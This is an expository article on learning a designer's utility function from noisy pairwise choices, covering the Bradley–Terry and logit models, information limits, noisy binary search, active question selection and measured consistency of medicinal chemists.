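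Error rates can show the size of each gap, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise will solve this problem in practice. Noise may not track the strength of a preference consistently, and even if it does, the observer has to know the relationship in advance. They also prove that one natural relationship doesn't help, in which the Bradley–Terry worths are the utilities themselves instead of their exponentials. A response with utility 0.2 then beats one with utility 0.1 two times in three, and a response with utility 0.02 beats one with utility 0.01 equally often. Dividing every utility on a query by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the observer cannot tell which queries matter most. The possible loss in this case grows in proportion to m, although the proof also allows a wider range of utilities.

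The bracket example shows how much depends on this assumption. If brackets A, B and C have worths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the engineer chooses A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. For an engineer whose utility is the logarithm of worth, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. For one whose utility is worth itself, the first gap is 2.7 times the second. Both engineers make the same choices at the same rates, so an observer can't tell them apart by watching more choices between brackets. Treating equal error rates as equal gaps in utility gives the logarithmic version, but using an engineer's errors to measure what the engineer values requires a further assumption.

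Asking people directly how strongly they prefer one option avoids the problem. Whitfill and Slocum had five annotators state what they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that each answer took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. In one experiment the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so the annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated payments favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The overall gain was modest, but in the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time.

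Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they don't follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the model describes the noise in repeated answers to one question and doesn't predict how gaps vary from one question to the next.

### Biases that make behaviour more informative

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested whether systematic biases, and not just random errors, can help an observer. It used simulated people because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a volunteer and have no independent record of what the volunteer wants.

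Each simulated person planned a series of actions to collect reward. A perfect planner values an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what is likely to follow, and always takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues changed one part of that calculation at a time. A planner with Boltzmann noise usually took the best action, but not always. Other planners misjudged their control over events, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about their luck. One compressed large gains and losses and weighted losses differently, as in prospect theory, and another gave more weight to the most intense moment of an experience than to the total. The last three were short-sighted. One discounted the future steeply, one planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and one used hyperbolic discounting, which penalizes delay most heavily in the near future.

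The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the type and strength of the bias, watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. With 30 steps, every bias except the one from prospect theory had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from the perfect planner. The observer learned most from a strongly optimistic planner, then from one that greatly underestimated its own control, and then from one with Boltzmann noise at β = 10. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the experiment shows only that bias can help.

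In a small grid of ice, holes and two rewards, a perfect planner makes the same detour around a hole to reach the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so only this planner's route shows whether the smaller reward has value.

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a driving simulation, where a driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The driver gave one of four possible weights to keeping to a target speed, and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, and the observer's log loss (the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true weight) was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing among four equally likely weights. When drivers planned only three steps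 ahead, those who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake, and the others merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about as good as narrowing four possibilities to two.

The clearest case is their Proposition 2. A person repeatedly chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth θ, where θ is a positive whole number that the observer wants to know. A perfect chooser takes the second action every time, whatever θ is, so the observer learns nothing about θ from the choices. A Boltzmann-rational chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. Anyone who knows β and that exact probability can therefore calculate θ.

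All of these gains require the observer to have the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat every biased planner as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it inferred rewards so poorly that it could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial beliefs. On the ice, a short-sighted planner heads for a poor reward nearby because it cannot see the better one further off. An observer who assumes only random noise concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good. Using the wrong model harmed inference by much more than inference differed between biases. In many cases, though, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming random noise, and so did assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness.

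### How much noise is best

If neither perfect choices nor coin flips reveal the size of a gap, some amount of noise in between must reveal it best. Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down an unknown quantity. After n answers, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(n × information).

Let Δ be the utility gap and q the probability that the engineer picks the better design, so q = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)). A small change in the gap changes q by βq(1 − q) times as much, and the variance of a single answer is q(1 − q). The information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

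information about Δ = β²q(1 − q).

As β rises from zero, β² grows because the choices respond more sharply to the gap. Meanwhile q(1 − q) shrinks because the engineer makes fewer errors to count, and eventually it shrinks much faster than β² grows. For a fixed gap, setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

βΔ(2q − 1) = 2,

and the solution is βΔ ≈ 2.4, where q is about 92%. The most informative engineer for measuring a given gap therefore picks the worse design about once in twelve questions. For deciding only which design is better, a higher β is always an advantage.

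The next table gives the approximate number of answers an observer needs to measure a gap with a standard error of 10%. The same numbers apply when β is unknown and the observer measures the gap in log odds, because a percentage error doesn't depend on the unit.

| β × gap | Better design wins | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
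| 8 | 99.97% | 4,700 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Small utility gaps are hard to measure because the answers are close to coin flips, and large ones are hard to measure because there are hardly any errors. If an engineer chooses A over C in all of 100 questions, the observer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which puts the log odds above about 3.5. But log odds of 5, 50 or 500 fit the answers at least as well. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so their choices make the two improvements look equally important.

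The same arithmetic limits how an observer could use Proposition 2. With β = 1, even 200,000 choices would include only about nine errors if θ is 10 and about three if θ is 11.

An observer cannot set an engineer's β, but can choose which designs to compare. Suppose A and C are 10 apart with β = 1, and three other designs in the catalogue divide the gap into four steps of 2.5. Asking about each step 57 times, for about 230 answers in total, and adding the four estimates gives the whole gap to within 10%. Comparing A with C directly would take 22,000 answers to reach the same precision. The number of answers needed stays the same however large the gap is, provided there are enough designs to keep the steps near the best size. The estimate can still be too large if neighbouring designs are easy to compare for some other reason, such as differing in only one attribute, because the engineer will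 then make few errors and each step will look larger than it is.

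## How many answers an observer needs

An observer usually wants to identify the engineer's utility function from many candidates before the engineer loses patience, and seldom needs the exact size of one utility gap. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study messages sent over unreliable lines, sets a minimum on the number of answers this takes.

### An answer as a message over a noisy line

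Suppose the observer wants to know what the engineer would pay to save a kilogram, and has 100 equally likely candidates, from €1 to €100. Each question offers two brackets, one of them a kilogram lighter but some number of euros more expensive. If the engineer never errs, seven questions are enough, because each answer can halve the list.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A hundred equally likely prices have an entropy of log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. An event with probability p has an entropy of

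H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The mutual information between an answer and the price is the average amount by which the answer reduces the entropy of the price. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which knowing the price would reduce the entropy of the answer:

information = H(answer) − H(answer, given the price).

The answer to a choice between two brackets has at most one bit of entropy. If the engineer has a constant flip rate p, H(p) bits of entropy remain once the price is known, so an answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits of information. This is the capacity of a channel that flips each bit with probability p. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) also models answers with a noisy channel, where the designer's true answer is the input and the recorded answer is the output. It proves that the recorded answer carries the same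 amount of information about the designer's preferences as about the true answer.

Dividing 6.64 bits by the capacity and rounding up gives the smallest number of questions that could identify the price.

| Flip rate | Bits per answer, at most | Questions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 36 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 229 |

When the flip rate p is near 50%, the capacity is about 2(½ − p)²/ln 2, so halving the distance between p and 50% means the observer needs about four times as many questions. This limit applies to any observer, including one the engineer doesn't want to learn the utility function. But the number of questions is finite at every constant flip rate below 50%, so this kind of noise only delays the observer.

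### Searching with unreliable answers

An observer can cope with errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. At a flip rate of 25%, the observer would have to ask each of the seven questions 21 times, or 147 answers in all, to have a 95% chance of getting them all right. Repeating each question only until one answer leads by five takes about ten answers per question, or 70 in all. Gu and Xu (2023) analyse this rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. Both methods still waste answers because they require near certainty about each question before moving on, even though later answers would tend to expose an early mistake.

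A better method, noisy binary search, never rules out a price completely:

1. Give each of the 100 prices a probability of 1%.
2. Ask about the amount that splits the total probability in half, which is €50.50 at the start.
3. Multiply the probability of every price that agrees with the answer by 1 − p, and of every price that disagrees by p. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
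4. Go back to step 2, and stop when one price reaches 95%.

Suppose the flip rate is 25% and the engineer turns down the lighter bracket at €50.50. The probability of each price up to €50 rises to 1.5%, and that of each higher price falls to 0.5%. The point that splits the probability in half is now about €33.50. If the engineer accepts the lighter bracket at that amount, each price from €34 to €50 has a probability of about 2.2%, and every other price about 0.75%. Prices above €50 together still have 37% of the probability, so later answers can correct the first one if it was a mistake.

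Burnashev and Zigangirov showed in 1974 that a version of this search comes close to the information limit. Their paper was in Russian, and two computer scientists reinvented the method in 2008 with a flawed proof, which Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, repaired. Gu and Xu then found how many questions the best possible method needs on average. For n candidates and a permitted error probability ε, the number is close to

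(1 − ε) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/ε) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The first term is the number of questions needed to find the right candidate. The second is the number needed to confirm it against its neighbours, with a factor of 2 because it has one on each side. The 1 − ε is there because an observer who may be wrong about 5% of engineers can guess for 5% of them without asking any questions. With 100 prices and ε at 5%, the formula gives about 15, 44 and 290 questions at flip rates of 10%, 25% and 40%. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only for very long lists, but they are not far above the minimum.

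If the utility function has several unknown weights, the candidates no longer lie along a line, and there may be no question that splits them evenly. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, has the observer ask whichever question comes closest to an even split and update the probabilities as before, using an assumed flip rate somewhat above the real one so that no answer moves them too far. With N candidates, the chance of naming the wrong one after n questions is then at most

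N e^(−λn),

so about ln(N/ε)/λ questions are enough. Here λ depends on the flip rate and on how varied the available questions are. The proof requires that the observer can get from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the answer of only one candidate. Nowak's bound for simple repetition is worse by a further logarithmic factor.

Such a general guarantee is loose. For the 100 prices at a 25% flip rate, λ is at most about 0.034, which gives about 230 questions instead of 44. But the bound shows how the number of questions grows as the utility function gets more complicated. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the logarithm of the number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of attributes and to the number of decimal places the observer wants. Going from two attributes to six therefore takes only a few times as many questions.

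### Why the last steps are the slowest

Engineers make more mistakes when two options are nearly tied, although these proofs assume a constant flip rate for convenience. The engineer from earlier values a saved kilogram at €12, and their log odds of accepting fall by 0.5 for each extra euro. They practically never pay €50 for the lighter bracket, and they turn it down only 12% of the time at €8, but at €11.50 they accept it 56% of the time. An observer therefore needs only about one question for each of the first few halvings of the price range, and uses most of the answers to narrow down the last few euros.

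The logit model shows how steeply the cost rises. If two designs have a utility gap of Δ, then ln((1 − p)/p) equals βΔ, and for small gaps 1 − 2p is about βΔ/2. An observer who repeats the question until one answer leads by enough therefore needs about

2 ln(1/ε) / (βΔ)²

answers to decide which design is better. The cost is proportional to 1/(βΔ)², so halving the gap quadruples it. The next table gives the average number of answers for 95% confidence.

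| β × gap | Flip rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 22 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 87 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 540 |

Measuring a gap costs far more. When β times the gap is 0.5, getting within 10% takes about 1,700 answers.

Elicitation slows down as it progresses, because a good tool soon stops showing designs the engineer would never want, and the remaining questions compare good designs with similar utilities. Utility functions also tend to be flat near their peak. If the best thickness for a bracket is 5 millimetres and the utility of thickness t is −(t − 5)², the utility gap between 5 and 5.5 millimetres is 0.25, and the gap between 5 and 5.25 is only 0.0625. Halving the distance from the best thickness divides the gap by four and multiplies the number of answers needed to tell the two designs apart by sixteen.

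The observer can reduce the number of answers needed by asking about designs on either side of the peak. To find out whether the best thickness is 5 or 5.25 millimetres, the tool could show the engineer brackets of 3.25 and 7.25 millimetres. If the peak is at 5.25, the two brackets are equally good. If it is at 5, the thinner one is better by 2, and with β = 1 the engineer chooses it 88% of the time. A few dozen answers would be enough to distinguish the two cases. This method depends on knowing that utility falls equally fast on both sides. If the real curve is lopsided, the observer will put the peak in the wrong place.

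A mistake also does the engineer the least harm when two options are nearly tied. An observer who cannot tell whether 5 or 5.25 millimetres is better can recommend either and lose at most 0.0625 in utility. Gretta and Price (2023) allow for this tolerance in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*. Their method assumes only that the probability of one answer rises along the list, and it looks for any point where that probability is within a set margin of a target such as 50%. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length and with the inverse square of the margin.

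The method starts with the Bayesian search described above. When the real probabilities are closer to 50% than assumed, the search may keep moving among several good candidates without settling on one. Gretta and Price showed that a reasonable share of the candidates it visits are good, so they pick a few of these and run a cruder search on them. In their simulations with a billion candidates and a margin of 10 percentage points, careful repetition took 2.3 times as many answers as this method. An older method from 2007 has a better theoretical growth rate than repetition, but they estimate that it would need a list of more than 10 to the power 10¹¹ candidates to show any advantage. Growth rates are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for the short lists in most design problems.

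### Many designs at once

When no short list of attributes explains the engineer's preferences, the observer has to estimate a separate utility for each design. Shah and colleagues worked out the minimax error for this problem, the error of the best possible method in the worst case. With d designs and n comparisons, the squared error summed over the designs is of order d²/n, provided the observer chooses well which pairs to compare. The squared error per design is then of order d/n, so twice as many designs need about twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

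Which pairs the observer asks about can change the growth rate itself. Suppose an observer can collect 1,900 answers about 20 brackets with similar utilities, and β is 1. The table shows how precisely the observer can measure the utility gap between two brackets under three plans.

| Plan | Answers per pair | Brackets measured | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each bracket with the next in a chain | 100 | The two ends | 0.87 |
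| Compare every bracket with one reference bracket | 100 | Any two others | 0.28 |
| Compare every pair | 10 | Any two | 0.20 |

The chain gives poor estimates because errors add up across all 19 links between its ends. For chains, the summed error is at least of order d³/n. The same lower bound holds when the designs form two thoroughly compared groups with a single pair linking them. That pair is enough with unlimited data, but with limited data the observer's estimate of the gap between the groups depends entirely on the answers about it. No plan has a better error growth rate than comparing every pair, but this takes at least 190 answers for 20 brackets. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend a sparse network in which each design is compared with only a few others but no group of designs is poorly connected to the rest.

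An observer should compare designs widely when their utilities are similar, and go through intermediate designs when the utilities are far apart. The minimax rates hold for a fixed range of utilities, and the error grows without limit as that range widens. For a large gap, as found earlier, a chain of small steps needs far fewer answers than a direct comparison.

The theory describes how the number of answers needed grows more precisely than it gives the number itself. In a 2014 version of the analysis for the logit model, the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000 even for a moderate range of utilities. Simulations are more helpful. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, the error was between 0 and 9 times d²/n for good networks. They also proved that letting people pick the best of several designs, instead of the better of two, changes only the constant.

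The number of answers needed grows at the same rate for numerical scores as for comparisons, so the better format depends partly on how noisy each answer is. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks, such as judging the areas of circles and the relevance of search results. In every task, direct comparisons were faster and more consistent or accurate than comparisons derived from the workers' scores. A score carries more detail than a choice, so comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

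The number of answers needed also depends on what the observer wants to know. Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, study yes-or-no questions whose answers are flipped with a constant probability. Suppose a tool asks an engineer whether each of n features is unacceptable. Finding out whether any feature is unacceptable takes a number of questions proportional to n, as it would without noise. Counting the unacceptable features takes about n log n questions, because a single undetected error makes the count wrong.

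### Choosing the next question

A choice between two designs gives the observer at most one bit of information, and the question whose answer is hardest to predict may give much less. An answer can be unpredictable because the observer doesn't know the engineer's tastes or because the engineer has no clear preference, and it is informative only to the extent that the first cause applies.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal, a popular method for choosing which questions a robot asks to learn a person's utility function. The method selects questions to rule out as many candidate utility functions as possible. A robot that knows only that its user wants it to reach for plates at between 0 and 10 metres per second would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by the method's own standard, no question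 beats one with two identical options, even though the answer would reveal nothing about the user's preferences. The method had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find the highest-scoring question.

Mutual information avoids the problem by subtracting the engineer's own uncertainty from the observer's:

value of a question = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the utility function).

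The average is over the utility functions that the observer still considers possible. Suppose there are two equally likely ones. In one, the engineer cares mostly about weight, and in the other, mostly about cost. The observer could ask about any of three pairs of brackets.

| Pair | Picks the first if weight matters most | Picks the first if cost matters most | Observer's prediction | Information |
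|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical brackets | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Light and expensive, or heavy and cheap | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Much lighter and slightly more expensive, or the reverse | 99% | 40% | 69.5% | 0.36 bits |

The first two answers are equally hard to predict, but the first gives the observer no useful information about the designer's utility function, while the second is the most informative answer available. The third is easier to predict than the first but gives the observer much more information.

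Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) made this criterion practical for preferences in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Directly calculating how much each answer would reduce uncertainty about the utility function requires updating the observer's beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question. The form above needs only the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and the same beliefs can be used for every question. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because it favours questions for which the possible utility functions give confident but different predictions. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses it to choose pairs of designs that reveal a designer's trade-off weights.

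The criterion often favours pairs that differ a lot on each attribute but have nearly equal overall utility. If the engineer who values a kilogram at €12 chooses between brackets that differ by one kilogram and about €12, the observer would need about 64 answers to estimate that value with a standard error of €0.50. If the brackets differ by two kilograms and about €24, 16 answers are enough, because each euro of error in the estimate has twice the effect on the log odds. The real reduction is probably smaller, since people find very different designs harder to compare.

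Bıyık and colleagues showed that when the tool picks from a fixed list of questions, choosing one at a time comes close to the best sequence, though it isn't guaranteed to find it. They also derived a rule for when to stop. If each question carries a penalty measured in the same units as information, the tool should stop when no question is expected to yield more information than its penalty. In their tests with simulated robots and a real one, users found the questions easier than those from volume removal, and learning was faster in simulation.

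Information about the utility function is only a proxy for what the engineer wants, which is a good design. A tool that picks questions to maximize this information may ask about trade-offs that don't affect the final choice. Houlsby and colleagues chose the criterion partly because it doesn't require specifying a particular decision. That is an advantage when nobody knows how the results will be used, but in a design tool their use is usually known.

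### When the same mistake comes back

Most of these calculations assume that each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. But an engineer who misreads a drawing may misread it the same way next time, or may remember the earlier answer and repeat it. If an engineer has a 10% chance of being wrong about a pair of brackets and always gives the same answer, the observer is as likely to be wrong after asking a hundred times as after asking once.

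In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) assumed that errors are independent across pairs and that repeating a question always gives the same answer. Under these assumptions, even an observer who asks about every pair cannot reliably recover the full ranking. When two designs are next to each other in the true ranking, all the other designs are either better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is better. With 100 designs and a 10% error rate, the answers for about 10 of the 99 neighbouring pairs will be wrong, however often the observer asks.

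Still, wrong answers mostly leave designs near their true ranks. Geissmann and colleagues give a method for sorting n designs when the error rate is below 25%. It very probably places every design within a distance of order log n of its true rank, and they prove that no method can do better in general. The average design is off by a number of places that doesn't grow with the length of the list. The method also needs only about as many comparisons as sorting without errors, up to a constant factor. It places a new design by comparing it with several designs of known approximate rank, instead of repeating one comparison, so a few wrong answers don't determine where the design goes.

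The same approach works for trade-offs. To check whether an engineer would pay €11 to save a kilogram, an observer can ask about brackets for different machines, or about paying €22 to save two kilograms. If each of five such questions has an independent 10% chance of a persistent error, the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. The noisy binary search for the price of a kilogram still works if it uses a new pair of brackets for each question.

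Asking more questions corrects for mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. If the engineer consistently overlooks shipping costs, every answer about money will contain the same error, and the answers will agree on the wrong price. An observer can see that repeated answers match, but can't tell from this whether they are correct. Persistent errors can therefore hide some details permanently, such as the order of neighbouring designs, even when the errors are random. They can hide much more when they share a cause.

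### From uncertain preferences to uncertain designs

After any realistic number of questions, the observer will still be unsure about the weights, and how much this matters depends on the design problem. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Decision Uncertainty from Preference Uncertainty*, traced the effect of this uncertainty for a tracked ground vehicle with six adjustable dimensions. The designer wants a short vehicle with little rear overhang, a small turning circle and a large area of track on the ground. A longer frame puts more track on the ground but makes the vehicle harder to turn.

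Liu and colleagues represented uncertainty about the four weights by giving each a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, cut off at zero. They drew 1,000 sets of weights and computed the best vehicle for each. With Ackermann steering, which turns the wheels as in a car, all four objectives were linear in the vehicle's dimensions. A linear problem always has a best design at a corner of the permitted region, and only five designs came up in the 1,000 draws.

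| Axle mount inset (inches) | Underbody length (inches) | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 34 | 50.5% |
| 6 | 34 | 18.6% |
| 4.5 | 132 | 16.1% |
| 4.5 | 34 | 12.1% |
| 0 | 132 | 2.7% |

The other four dimensions were the same in all five designs, so further questions about the weights could not affect them. But the length was at its minimum in 81% of draws and at its maximum in the rest. A tool that reported only the most likely design would not show that a modest change in the weights could make the vehicle almost 100 inches longer.

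Skid steering turns the vehicle by driving its two tracks at different speeds. With this steering, the turning objective was quadratic and the best design changed smoothly with the weights. Liu and colleagues measured the spread of recommended designs by the Fréchet variance, which here is the average squared distance from the mean design after rescaling the dimensions.

| Uncertainty about the weights | Spread with Ackermann steering | Spread with skid steering |
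|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.027 |
| Variance 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.228 |
| Variance 1.0 | 0.318 | 0.314 |

Cutting the variance of the weights from 0.5 to 0.1 would typically take about five times as many answers. That cut in variance reduced the spread by a factor of more than eight with skid steering, but only by about half with Ackermann steering, where the design can still jump from one corner to another. When Liu and colleagues instead tripled the average weight on the turning circle and left the variance at 0.5, the spread with Ackermann steering fell to 0.009. A designer who cares that much about turning gets practically the same vehicle whatever the exact weights are, so asking more questions would be a waste of time.

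Liu and colleagues suggest that a wide spread indicates the observer should ask more questions, although they assumed distributions instead of eliciting anyone's preferences. But the spread can exaggerate the need for more answers. At the weights where the best design jumps from a short vehicle to a long one, the two have equal utility, so a designer close to that point would lose little by getting either. A better test of whether to keep asking is how much utility the designer can expect to lose if the tool recommends the design it currently ranks highest.

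## How consistent designers and other experts are

The number of answers an observer needs depends heavily on the engineer's flip rate. Researchers can't measure this rate directly because they don't know which design the engineer really prefers, so they ask the same question twice and count how often the answers match.

### From repeat agreement to a flip rate

Suppose the engineer has the same flip rate p on every question, and a mistake the first time doesn't make a mistake the second time any more likely. The two answers match if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are wrong, which has probability p². Repeat agreement a is therefore

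a = (1 − p)² + p² = 1 − 2p(1 − p),

and solving for the flip rate gives

p = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

| Repeat agreement | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 60% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% |

This estimate is too low when people remember their earlier answers or repeat the same errors. If an engineer misreads one pair in ten the same way every time, repeat agreement is 100% and the formula gives a flip rate of zero.

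The flip rate estimated from repeat agreement is also too low when some pairs are harder than others. Suppose an engineer never errs on 60% of the pairs and practically guesses on the other 40%. The answers match on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones, so repeat agreement is 80%. The average flip rate is 20%, but an estimate that treats all pairs as equally hard would put it at 11%. With independent errors, 80% agreement is consistent with any average flip rate from 11% to 20%, depending on how difficulty varies. Asking a third time doesn't narrow this range, because all three answers would match on 70% of the pairs whether difficulty is equal or split as in this example. With four askings the difference is still small, as all four answers would match on 62% of the pairs if difficulty is equal and 65% if it is split.

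An observer can keep remembered answers from affecting the results by asking each question only once and looking for circles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If errors are independent and every answer has the same probability p of being flipped, three designs form a circle with probability p(1 − p), half the rate at which repeated answers disagree. An engineer with 80% repeat agreement should therefore produce circles in about 10% of triples. If an engineer produces that many circles but repeats every answer exactly, persistent errors or remembered answers are a likely explanation.

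### Medicinal chemists

Some of the best data on designers come from drug discovery, where chemists decide which molecules to pursue. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected over 5,000 choices between pairs of molecules from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. The chemists imagined they were early in the search for a drug and picked the molecule they would follow up. Choung and colleagues deliberately kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly and rely on intuition.

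They first ran two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. Each chemist judged 200 different pairs and then 20 repeats, with the order and the position on the screen shuffled. Choung and colleagues measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When both answers are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement rate. The chemists' kappa with themselves was 0.60 in one round and 0.59 in the other, which corresponds to about 80% repeat agreement and a flip rate of 11%.

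However, the raw repeat agreement that Choung and colleagues list for each chemist averages about 90%, which would put the flip rate near 5%. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Several chemists have 92.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.69, which implies chance agreement of about 75%. Chance agreement that high would require them to give one of the two answers about 85% of the time, but no chemist favoured one side of the screen more than 57% of the time. A range of 5–11% is therefore safer than either figure. The estimate for any one chemist is much less certain. If 16 of 20 repeats match, the flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

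The chemists agreed less with each other than with themselves. The equivalent kappa for a group was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, or about 70% and 66% agreement. If their choices differed only through independent errors, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. Dividing the kappa between chemists by the kappa within chemists removes the effect of such errors and gives 0.67 and 0.54. Two chemists who never erred would therefore still disagree on about 17% of pairs in the first round and 23% in the second. Asking more questions would not remove this disagreement, because the chemists want different things.

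For the main study, Choung and colleagues stopped repeating questions and treated all the chemists as one source of answers. They trained a neural network to score each molecule, using the logit model to turn differences in score into choice probabilities. They judged the network by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the network favours the left molecule more strongly in a randomly chosen pair where the chemist picked it than in one where the chemist picked the right molecule. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

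In cross-validation, which tests a model on answers left out of its training, AUROC rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising. Disagreement among the chemists made a perfect score of 1 impossible. If two chemists agree on about two thirds of pairs, even a network that matched the group's shared preferences exactly would score only about 0.8. Five thousand noisy answers therefore brought the score most of the way to that limit, even though the software selected pairs for which its predictions were uncertain, and these may have been harder than average. But the network learned a blend of 35 people's preferences, which may not match any one chemist's.

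An earlier study found less consistency. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to review about 4,000 molecular fragments in eight batches and select those worth developing. About 227 fragments appeared in more than one batch. On a scale from 0 to 1 that counts both shared selections and shared rejections, chemists' decisions on the same fragments in different batches had an average similarity of 0.52, ranging from 0.37 to 0.82. The average similarity between different chemists' decisions was 0.28.

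Two people who each accepted half the fragments at random would score about 0.33 on this measure, even though they would make the same decision about half the time. For a chemist who accepts half the fragments, a score of 0.52 means making the same decision about 68% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 20%. The average score between chemists is below 0.33 because their standards differed so much, with acceptance rates ranging from 7% to 97%. Asking chemists to choose between two molecules avoids this problem, since a strict chemist and a lenient one can still pick the same molecule. This may partly explain why Choung and colleagues found more agreement.

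Kutchukian and colleagues also built models to predict each chemist's selections. Most needed only one or two kinds of information, such as a fragment's size or the arrangement of its rings, although the chemists reported using about eight. One chemist's selections depended mainly on size, which that chemist hadn't mentioned. Designers' accounts of their criteria are therefore a poor substitute for their choices. Chemists also applied the same criterion differently. For example, ring arrangement mattered to both chemist 10 and chemist 16, but chemist 10 liked small unfused rings and chemist 16 avoided them.

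A good knowledge of chemistry may not reduce the number of answers an observer needs. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,000 of the Novartis pairs, with the molecules written in text notation. Many of the models did no better than guessing, although the best of them correctly answered almost twice as many general chemistry questions as the best human in the study. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that a newer system scored 56% on the 2025 benchmark's preference questions, four percentage points below the best of 31 earlier models.

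Random guessing on 1,000 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so 60% is better than chance. But a prediction that is right 60% of the time provides only about 0.03 bits of information. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these systems and may do better, but the chemists' disagreements limit any prediction based on shared taste to about 80% accuracy. To exceed that, an observer would have to learn about the particular chemist.

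### Choices close to a tie

The Novartis trial rounds repeated both easy and hard pairs, but a good elicitation tool soon concentrates on the hard ones, where the designs have similar utilities. Experiments on risky choices give a better idea of how people choose between such similar options.

Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, had 89 students choose between gambles. They adjusted one of the prizes over seven choices, halving the range each time, to find the amount that made the two gambles equally attractive. When the students later faced the last choice from one of these searches again, they gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. Aydogan and Gao note that reversal rates of up to a third are common in this kind of research.

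Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018), in *Ambiguity preferences for health*, used a similar procedure with 65 students, who chose between imaginary drugs that might lengthen or shorten their lives. In 12 tasks, the students had to make the third choice of the search again. Most were already close to indifference at that point, and the students' two answers matched 76% of the time.

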